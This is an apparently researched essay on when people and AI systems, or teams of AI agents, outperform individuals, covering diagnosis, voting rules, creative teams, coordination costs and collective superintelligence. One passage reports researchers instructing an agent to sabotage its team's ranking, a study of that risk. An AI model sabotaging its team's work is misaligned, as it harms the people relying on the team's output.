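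Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists only pneumonia, and a model with a weight of 1.5 ranks a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. The clot gets 1.5 points and pneumonia gets 1 + 1.5/2 = 1.75. The physician can therefore move the model's second choice into first place despite having less weight. If each named only one diagnosis, the model's would always win.

Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five together did better than 85% of physicians. Adding one physician to any of the models still improved the results, and adding more physicians improved them further. Groups of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped groups a little.

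Mixed groups did better because physicians and models made different mistakes. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. The vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another while the right one accumulates points. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

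Zöller and colleagues think the gain would be smaller in real clinics, because the platform's editors may have favoured cases with teaching value over very common or very rare ones. The study also used five models from 2023 and early 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 and Mistral Large), and no one appears to have repeated it with newer ones by December 2026. The best of the five gained least from the physicians, so a much better model would probably gain even less.

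### Taking turns

Mixed groups can also do well when members build on each other's work. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, the player saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. A game had ten turns of ten guesses each, and after each turn the best guess went to the next player as a hint. In the mixed games, each turn was randomly assigned to a person or to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025.

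| Players | Average best score per turn |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |

Mixed groups scored higher than groups of people, which scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Gemini nearly always guessed words close to the hint, even when the hint had a poor score. People were more willing to try something quite different, which gave Gemini a better place to search. Gemini did much better in games with people than in games without them, while people did about as well with or without Gemini. This fits Hong and Page's argument that solvers help each other when they get stuck in different places.

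The games with two AI systems tested whether any mixture would help as much as adding people. Replacing about half of the Gemini players with GPT-5.1 raised the score by 7.6 points, about a third of the 22.5-point gain from replacing about half with people. Making Gemini's guesses more random did not help.

The mixed groups' advantage over all-human groups was mostly speed, since the all-human groups caught up in the last two turns. People were also better than the AI systems at this game, and adding them might help less with a newer model that explores more widely.

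### When the person has the last word

In the inventory experiment, people and the AI system achieved synergy with the usual arrangement, in which the person decides after seeing the system's advice. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 69 participants in a classroom played games in which they ordered stock without knowing future demand. A standard formula recommended an order in every period. In each game, the participant either decided with only the formula's recommendation, decided after also reading a language model's recommendation and reasoning, or let the model decide and gave it guidance every four periods.

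| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with the formula and a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Person, with the formula and the model's advice | 0.534 |

*Scores are profits on a common scale. Higher is better.*

People with the model's advice scored 10.8% higher than the model alone. People helped most when the model had overlooked something, such as an order lost in transit. When people could only give general guidance, the model did slightly worse than without them.

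The average score could have risen without any player beating both the model and their own unaided score, if weak players had copied the model and strong players had ignored it. The researchers therefore compared the whole range of scores. If 50% of people with the model's advice exceed some score that is higher than the model's own, but only 20% of people without its advice do, then at least 30% must have done better with the advice than either they or the model would have done alone. In the real games, this minimum was between 30% and 60%.

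### When people should outvote an AI system

These successes involved ranked lists, hints and orders of any size. On yes-or-no questions, it's easier to calculate when people's votes can improve on an AI system. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, two people are each right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The majority of the three is right only 86.8% of the time. The people change the result only when both disagree with the AI system. They correct a wrong answer on 4.9% of questions (0.1 × 0.7²) and overrule a right one on 8.1% (0.9 × 0.3²), so their votes lower accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

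More generally, if the AI system is right with probability *m* and each person with probability *p*, the two people improve on it only if

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]² > *m*/(1 − *m*)

If people are right 70% of the time, the left side is 5.4, so they can help an AI system only if it is right less than 84.5% of the time.

The same limit applies to a procedure that saves some of the people's time. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person judges it only if the first two disagree. This is as accurate as a majority vote of all three, because a third vote cannot change the result once two agree.

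Across six existing datasets on skin cancer, fake videos, political forecasts and repeat offending, the procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI system alone was even more accurate on all six, so the procedure is useful mainly where a person has to approve every decision.

A better rule gives more weight to more accurate members. If errors are independent, the best weight for a member who is right with probability *p* is the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The AI system in the example gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and each person gets 0.85. Two people together have 1.69, so they can't overrule the AI system, and the group's accuracy stays at 90%. Three people together have 2.54, so they can overrule it when they all agree. They correct a wrong answer in 3.4% of cases and overrule a right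 one in 2.4%, which raises accuracy to 91.0%.

If the AI system were right 99% of the time, it would take six people who all disagreed with it to overrule it. With exactly six people, the group would be right about 0.05 percentage points more often than the AI system alone, or one more correct answer in 2,200 cases.

Even the small gain from three people disappears if they share some of their errors. Suppose that in one case out of ten, all three repeat the same source, which is right 70% of the time. The correlation between their errors is then only 0.1. But if they can still overrule the AI system, they correct it in 3.8% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 4.9%, so accuracy falls to 88.9%.

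### Using confidence

A vote ignores how sure each member is. In a common statistical model, each member's evidence is a number that varies from case to case along a bell curve. Let *z* be the average distance of this number from the point of indecision, in standard deviations. A member with a *z* of 0.524 is right 70% of the time, and one with a *z* of 1.282 is right 90% of the time. If their evidence is independent, the best combination has

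*z* = √(0.524² + 1.282²) = 1.385

which means it is right 91.7% of the time. A single person can therefore improve on the better AI system, even though two people with plain votes could not. The person changes the answer only when the AI system is unsure and the person is very sure. This works only if both report their confidence accurately.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the same kind of model to make the stronger claim that above a certain threshold of error correlation, no rule that uses answers and confidence can beat both members. Their derivation of the threshold is unsound. Their formula for a team's accuracy implies that a team of two members who guess by tossing coins can be right 75% of the time. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, the paper reports a threshold of 0.8, but its general formula gives 3.2, and no correlation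 can exceed 1.

The claim also conflicts with their own model. If two members are equally accurate and their evidence has correlation *r*, the best combination multiplies their *z* by √[2/(1 + *r*)]. This factor shrinks as *r* rises but stays above 1 whenever *r* is less than 1, so equally accurate members gain from combining unless their evidence is perfectly correlated.

Guo and colleagues also report data on 4,000 pairs of a person and an image classifier. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3. That fits the weaker claim that shared errors reduce the benefit of combining judgements.

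### Failing on the same cases

Independent work doesn't guarantee independent errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 separately written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, expect the same of clinicians and language models. They point out that the tumours radiologists find difficult on mammograms also tend to be difficult for AI systems.

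They propose that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a model. Clinicians would record their diagnoses without seeing the model's, and the hospital would count how often both, only one or neither was right. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. Both are wrong in 15, so the model catches fewer of the clinicians' mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

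Low overlap can also disappear once the person and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which a model gave its diagnosis before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included everything on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore get it before showing the model the clinician's diagnosis.

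A person may still add more new information than a second model does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared online workers with two recent models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, while the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other.

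### Knowing which one is right

When a person and an AI system make different errors, the group benefits only if it can tell who is right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition for synergy without assumptions about confidence or correlation. Suppose the group keeps any answer on which the person and the AI system agree. As usual, for the group to beat the AI system, the person must overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. To beat the person as well, the group must be right more often than wrong when it follows the AI system against the person's first judgement.

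This derivation is correct, but it only identifies the source of any gain and doesn't explain how to obtain one. It is most useful for analysing experiments that recorded the person's judgement both before and after the AI system's advice.

Campagner and colleagues examined seven sets of clinical data of this kind and found synergy in three, all of them cases where people had been slightly more accurate than the AI system. In one, 21 specialists judged video clips of growths in the bowel. They were right to overrule the AI system 954 times and wrong to do so 251 times. They were right to switch to its answer 827 times and wrong to do so 540 times. Their final decisions were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for their first judgements and 73% for the AI system. The specialist and the AI system had both initially been wrong in 13.0% of readings, about twice the 6.3% expected if their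 errors were independent, so synergy is possible without independent errors.

In the other four sets, the AI system was more accurate than the people, who overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. When people initially disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 68% to 87% of the time, which suggests that they corrected it too often, or at least in the wrong cases. Campagner and his co-authors, who report these figures, instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

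Software that chooses between separate answers has not done much better. In Shi and colleagues' test, three people voted on each of 3,957 questions. Xu and colleagues used a similar method for their more varied questions. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares how two fine-tuned language models and a majority of experts judged 89 management research pitches.

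| Material | People | AI | At least one right | Result of choosing by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety questions | 62.5% | 65.3% | 78.0% | no average gain |
| Varied questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| Research pitches | 41.6% | 62.9% | 77.5% | – |

In each case, someone who always knew whom to believe could have reached about 78% accuracy. The tested rules achieved almost none of this possible improvement over the better source. On the safety questions, Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and other settings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source. One reason is that the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. When a right answer from Sonnet was compared with a wrong one, the right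 one had the higher stated confidence only about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Giving people the AI system's suggestions didn't solve the problem either, because it made them less useful as a check on the system's mistakes. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the voters were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet. They did better with the suggestions on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

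The research pitches show that independent errors aren't enough for a mixed group to beat the AI system alone. Both sides were wrong on 22.5% of the pitches, almost exactly the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent. But on the 45 pitches where only one side was right, the AI system was right 32 times and the experts 13 times. Without some way to identify those 13, the best policy is to follow the AI system every time. Adding a weaker judge can even make predictions worse. In a contest to predict the success of new ventures, described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human forecaster with the best model gave less accurate predictions than the model alone.

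### Do people still add accuracy?

The more accurate the AI system is compared with people, the stronger their evidence must be to justify overriding its answer. When the two are about equally accurate, even a modest ability to tell who is right can produce a gain, as it did for the bowel specialists. When the AI system is far better, people need specific evidence that it is wrong in that case, such as a lost order it has overlooked.

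Shared errors limit what any rule can achieve, because choosing between two wrong answers can't produce a right one. Within that limit, the result depends on how the group combines its members' input. Ranked lists let physicians improve on models that would have outweighed them in a simple vote, and the inventory players helped when they made the decision but not when they only gave guidance. On the safety questions, people could have corrected the AI system in 12.7% of cases, but no tested rule reliably identified those cases. Without a rule that does, a group will usually be most accurate if it accepts the answers of its better member, which is the AI system on a growing number of tasks.

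## What happens when AI agents join a working team or make up most of it?

Most experiments on people and AI systems end with a single judgement, such as a diagnosis or a price. Working teams also have to divide up a job, agree on a shared product and choose between ideas. Some recent experiments replace a human teammate with an AI system, and others use teams made up entirely of AI systems.

### An AI partner for making advertisements

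In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, chatting and editing text and pictures in a shared workspace. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit a finished ad.

People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each. Raters scored the text of these ads 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower on a seven-point scale. The wording also varied less between ads.

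The 50% figure is per person and doesn't count the agent as a worker. The total of 11,024 ads works out at about 5.8 for each person with an AI partner and 3.8 for each person with a human one. A pair of people therefore made about 7.7 ads, a third more than a person and an agent. An employer who pays wages only to people will still prefer the agent, because it gets more ads per paid worker.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show augmentation or synergy. Some of the gain may come from not having a human partner, because both people in a human pair had to approve each ad before submitting it.

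Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ detectably in clicks, cost per click or how long people read the report. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in click rate runs from about 6% lower to 4% higher for the AI-assisted ads, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

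Ju and Aral think that better text and worse images cancelled each other out, but their figures only weakly support this. The better text raised the click rate by about 1%, and image quality had almost no measurable effect on clicks, so there was little to cancel. The differences that raters noticed were probably too small to matter to people scrolling past.

People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. Those who wrote to the agent mostly about the task produced better ads that were no less varied. Human pairs who had friendlier conversations tended to produce more. But participants chose how to talk to their partners, so these patterns may reflect differences in skill or motivation.

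### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the solutions without knowing how people had produced them.

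| Who worked on the problem | Average quality | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

*Quality is in standard deviations above the average of people working alone without AI.*

One person with an AI assistant did about as well as two people without one. The assistant raised the quality of individual work by 0.37 standard deviations and that of pairs by 0.15, though the gain for pairs could be due to chance. When people had the assistant, adding a human colleague barely changed the average quality of their work.

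Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding solution, at 15.0%. However, a pair takes up two people's time. If two people worked separately with AI, and each had an independent 7.7% chance of an outstanding solution, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.923² = 14.8%, which is practically the same. The company would have to recognise the better proposal, but the two people wouldn't have to meet.

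People may find it harder to recognise their best idea when they work with AI. All participants wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. People with AI still ended up with better solutions because their initial ideas were better. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have praised weak ideas, or that people think less critically about ideas they haven't worked out themselves.

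The participants with AI also received an hour of training in how to use it, so the results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the training. Most partners had not worked together before, and they met only online. An established team might gain more from its human members.

### Using AI together or separately

A company might hope to improve on these results by telling teams how to use AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested one procedure on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Everyone had Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

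The pairs with the fixed procedure averaged 10.7 out of 22, while those without it averaged 15.6. The pairs with the procedure also produced no document in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for the others.

Part of the difference in scores may have other causes. The AI system that graded the plans favoured long documents, which accounts for about a third of the difference. The pairs with the procedure also worked in the afternoon, while the others worked in the morning. But to explain the whole gap, tiredness would need an effect almost three times the largest that researchers have measured.

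Many pairs never managed to hold the meeting. Those who did, and who used Copilot together as instructed, still averaged only 12.5, so the procedure probably took time away from writing. With only 30 minutes available, even a useful discussion may take more time than it is worth. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a practised team with a week would get the same result.

Letting people use AI as they like can make their individual work faster but harder for their team to follow. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) observed twelve AI researchers in three teams that each had 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper. Participants reported that AI sped up their individual work, but all three teams said they had more material than they could read and judge together. Members worked in private chats that their colleagues couldn't see, and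 one team received an AI-written summary full of unexplained acronyms.

Observers logged 33 uses of AI, and for 27 of them they recorded no decision about whether to accept the result. They may have missed some decisions, especially private ones. Two teams admitted they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one stopped using AI to design its experiment.

This pilot had no comparison group or quality scores, so it can't show that AI made the papers worse. Any team would also struggle to write a paper in 100 minutes. Sankaran and Banerjee propose comparing teams that share an AI assistant's context with teams whose members use it privately. If they are right, the teams with private assistants will evaluate a smaller share of the AI's output together.

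### Better individual work, less variety

When everyone consults the same AI system, each person's work can improve while the group's ideas become more alike. Farach and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

An invented example shows why this can matter. Suppose ten people each propose a product, and each proposal independently has a 10% chance of being a hit. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. An AI system then raises each proposal's chance to 15% but steers people towards the same few products. If the ten people propose only three different products, the chance of at least one hit falls to 1 − 0.85³ = 39%. They would need at least seven different products to beat the original 65%. Each person is still 50% more likely than before to propose a hit, so a manager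 who looks only at individual results will see an improvement.

In Ju and Aral's experiment, 1,258 teams worked with the same model, given the same basic instructions. People who left more of the writing to the model produced more similar ads. At Procter & Gamble, technical specialists working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. That helps a person who lacks a colleague's expertise, but it also removes one reason to consult both kinds of specialist.

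Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI did not narrow the gap in quality between the best and worst of a participant's five ideas. This doesn't show whether different participants had different ideas, since a hundred people could each submit the same five.

Less variety does no harm when a company wants consistent answers to customers' questions. It is most harmful when a group is searching for something new and can tell good ideas from bad ones, because then only the best idea matters.

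### Do teams of AI agents listen to their expert?

People sometimes leave the discussion to AI agents as well. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents use their best member's knowledge. Four agents each gave an answer, discussed the problem for four rounds and voted. In two tasks, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness in surviving a disaster, much as Meslec and colleagues' students had. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the reasoning behind the official ranking.

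The teams did at least as well as their average member but clearly worse than the expert. In an exercise about an imaginary crash on the moon, their rankings had errors 79% larger than the expert's. When the researchers told the team which agent was the expert, the errors were 82% larger, so the information made no real difference.

Human groups seem to make better use of a known expert. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people matched their expert's performance once they knew who it was. The agents more often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that compromised more tended to fall further behind the expert (r = 0.55 in the moon task). Compromise may also give teams some protection against sabotage, because the team's result hardly suffered when the researchers instructed one agent to sabotage the ranking.

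These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. Newer models may defer to an expert more readily. The researchers also tested teams that included much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Questions | Team not told who is best | Team told who is best | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
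| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues found that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert when they did not know who it was. They conclude that this range also holds for teams that do know, but on the hardest questions, knowing who the expert was reduced the shortfall from 41% to 24%. They define the expert as whichever model does best on each particular question. This is essentially the "truth wins" baseline, which the human groups in Tindale and Larson's data never reached either.

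The teams that were told which model was the expert did better than the best single model on four benchmarks and half a point worse on the fifth. In practice, nobody can tell a team which model is best on each new question. Without that information, the teams did slightly worse than the best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points worse in mathematics. Running only the best model would have worked at least as well for less money.

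### Which tasks gain from several agents

Discussion among equals is only one way to organise agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, agents work separately and software joins their outputs. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks it. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate, and a *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget.

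| Task | Team's score relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Finding information on the web | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Routine office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing software | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

*Each range covers the four kinds of team, averaged over models.*

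On average, the teams scored 0.3% lower than one agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis divides easily into parts. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines what they find. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, lays out the materials and crafts the object, and each step depends on the one before. Teams gave these steps to separate agents and used much of their budget on messages.

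Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, since the effect is no longer significant after adjusting for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The financial tasks also provide a counterexample, as OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone and 79% with a coordinator.

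The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures cause, not of how many more mistakes the teams make. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, independent teams on 63% and teams with a coordinator on 54%. A coordinator does seem to catch mistakes, but the practical difference is much smaller than the amplification figures suggest. The independent teams had no vote or other way to compare their answers, so their poor results are weak evidence about majority voting.

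These comparisons are more informative because the budgets are equal. *PACE* (2026) points out that comparing a team with one run of a single agent confuses the benefit of coordination with the benefit of making several attempts. As with human meetings, a fair test compares the team with the same amount of work done separately.

Later tests show that newer models don't automatically make better teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than a single agent, because the lead agent almost never delegated. Teams of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but scored the same or lower at about twice the cost.

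Several small teams can do better than one large one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes separate teams of ten cheap agents working on the same problem, with only the best result counting. For the same money, they beat a single large team and agents working alone. They also beat five runs of a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on four of eight tasks. On one of those four, which involved writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, eight teams scored 52.0 and the stronger model scored 47.9.

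The cheap teams benefit from being inconsistent when only the best result counts. Suppose a strong model scores 45 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and a cheap team scores 38 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs of the strong model will average about 47, and the best of eight cheap teams about 52. This works only if there is a reliable way to pick the best result. A computer can check a proof, but the product developers who used AI chose their own best idea only 37% of the time.

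### Costs that grow with size

Four members can form 6 pairs and sixteen can form 120, so keeping everyone informed becomes harder much faster than a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of reasoning steps that teams of *n* agents took:

steps = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent needed about 7 steps. The curve gives a total of about 24 steps for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Ten agents would take about 16 steps each, more than twice what one agent needs to do the whole job. The numbers depend on the team's structure, since agents that don't talk to each other need far fewer steps. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and that the amount rose in larger teams.

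An expert's influence also shrinks as a team grows. In Pappu and colleagues' survival tasks, teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two did, because more agents pulled the compromise away from the right answer.

In large teams, some members may do nothing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each of 4 to 16 imaginary researchers had their own agent. The agents could message each other and shared a computing budget too small for all the work. Teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause.

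People also tend to try less hard in groups, but the agents were probably inactive because nobody had given any of them the job of deciding whose work mattered most. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank the jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent acting for everyone, but teams serving sixteen users did not.

More communication doesn't always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients on a full calendar. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they shared only patient notes and the calendar, but in 69.5% when they could also message each other. When teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the necessary facts in 80% of cases. Human groups often fail because members don't share what they know, but these teams mostly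 failed because agents didn't act on what they knew. Clearer instructions, such as telling agents not to offer an urgent patient any alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate of teams that could message from 70.5% to 95.3%.

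## Can superhuman capability belong to a network instead of a single agent?

A team of AI agents often does no better than a single agent that costs the same to run. Even so, some researchers expect AI to surpass people first as a network of many agents, probably with people among them. If they are right, developers who test each model by itself could miss the network's superhuman capability.

### The network view

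In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intelligence far beyond the human level could take:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system in many very general fields.

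No member of a collective superintelligence has to be smarter than a person. The standard is still high, because the collective has to outperform existing systems, including today's companies and scientific communities. Bostrom expected collectives to be best at problems that members can divide up, work on in parallel and check separately.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of organising minds. Language allowed each generation to build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to coordinate work over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence, with eight billion people working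 alongside hundreds of billions of agents. Some of these agents would copy themselves, split up a problem and combine the results. They consider the picture of a single machine improving itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe how a network of narrower agents could have general ability together. They call this "patchwork AGI", where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any task people routinely do. For example, a financial report might need a coordinator and several specialist agents, none of which could produce it alone.

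In such a network, a better coordinator could suddenly get much more out of existing skills. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. An operator could push a group of agents past a threshold just by improving how they communicate, and tests of the individual agents would show no change.

Tomašev and colleagues argue partly that the strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so companies will buy cheaper specialists and connect them. That explains why large networks may form, but not why they would surpass the strongest model. They also count it as an advantage that agents can be copies of one model, which makes them easier to coordinate. But copies have the same skills, and a patchwork of specialists needs different ones. The case was also stronger in 2025, when they could cite evidence that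 most models were limited to software tasks of under three hours. The best models have since gone well beyond that limit, which leaves less for a network to add.

### How much the evidence supports it

Evans and his co-authors cite the 2010 experiments by Anita Woolley and others for the claim that intelligence has always involved the interaction of different perspectives. Those experiments give the claim little support. They summarised each group's ability in a single score, the c factor, which compares groups with each other and so can't show that a group surpassed its best member. Independent researchers have mostly failed to replicate the c factor. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay, in which Evans and his co-authors deny that intelligence is a single quantity.

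Their more interesting evidence comes from inside individual models. A *reasoning model* writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. They then used another AI model to search the steps for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and attempts to reconcile opposing views.

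DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective, after adjusting for length. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection to its own assumption about a molecule, while the ordinary model continued without correcting itself and got the answer wrong. This kind of internal debate was more common on harder problems.

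Two experiments suggest that the debate helps. In the first, strengthening an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation raised the accuracy of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In the second, small models began to question themselves during training that rewarded only right answers and correct formatting. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster early in this training than models that had practised on monologues.

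This is reasonable evidence that arguing several sides of a problem improves reasoning. It is weaker evidence for Evans and colleagues' conclusion that internal debate explains the advantage of the most advanced models, because the causal experiments used small models. The two papers are also not independent, since Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both. Other researchers describe the same behaviour without treating it as a society. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides the model's reasoning into phases of one process, in which the model defines the problem, works through it, reconsiders its work and gives a final answer.

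Under either description, all the "voices" come from one model and draw on the same information, so they can't correct each other the way separate experts can. If anything, the finding suggests that a network of separate agents is less necessary, because one model can apparently produce the debate on its own.

### One strong model, many copies

The rival view is that most of the capability comes from one very strong model, and a network is mainly a way to run more copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such a future in a 2024 essay as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

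Copies share many of their errors, so averaging their answers gains little. Searching for a solution is different if there is a reliable way to recognise one. If each separate attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The strength of the model matters a great deal even when thousands of copies are running. A model with a 1% chance of finding the key idea on each attempt has a 45% chance of finding it at least once in 60 attempts, and a 99.9% chance in 650. A weaker model with a 0.01% chance per attempt has only a 0.6% chance in 60 attempts, and would need about 6,000 attempts to reach 45%. If a model has no chance of finding the idea, running more copies won't help.

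In one example reported by Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, set the task and contributed little afterwards except encouragement.

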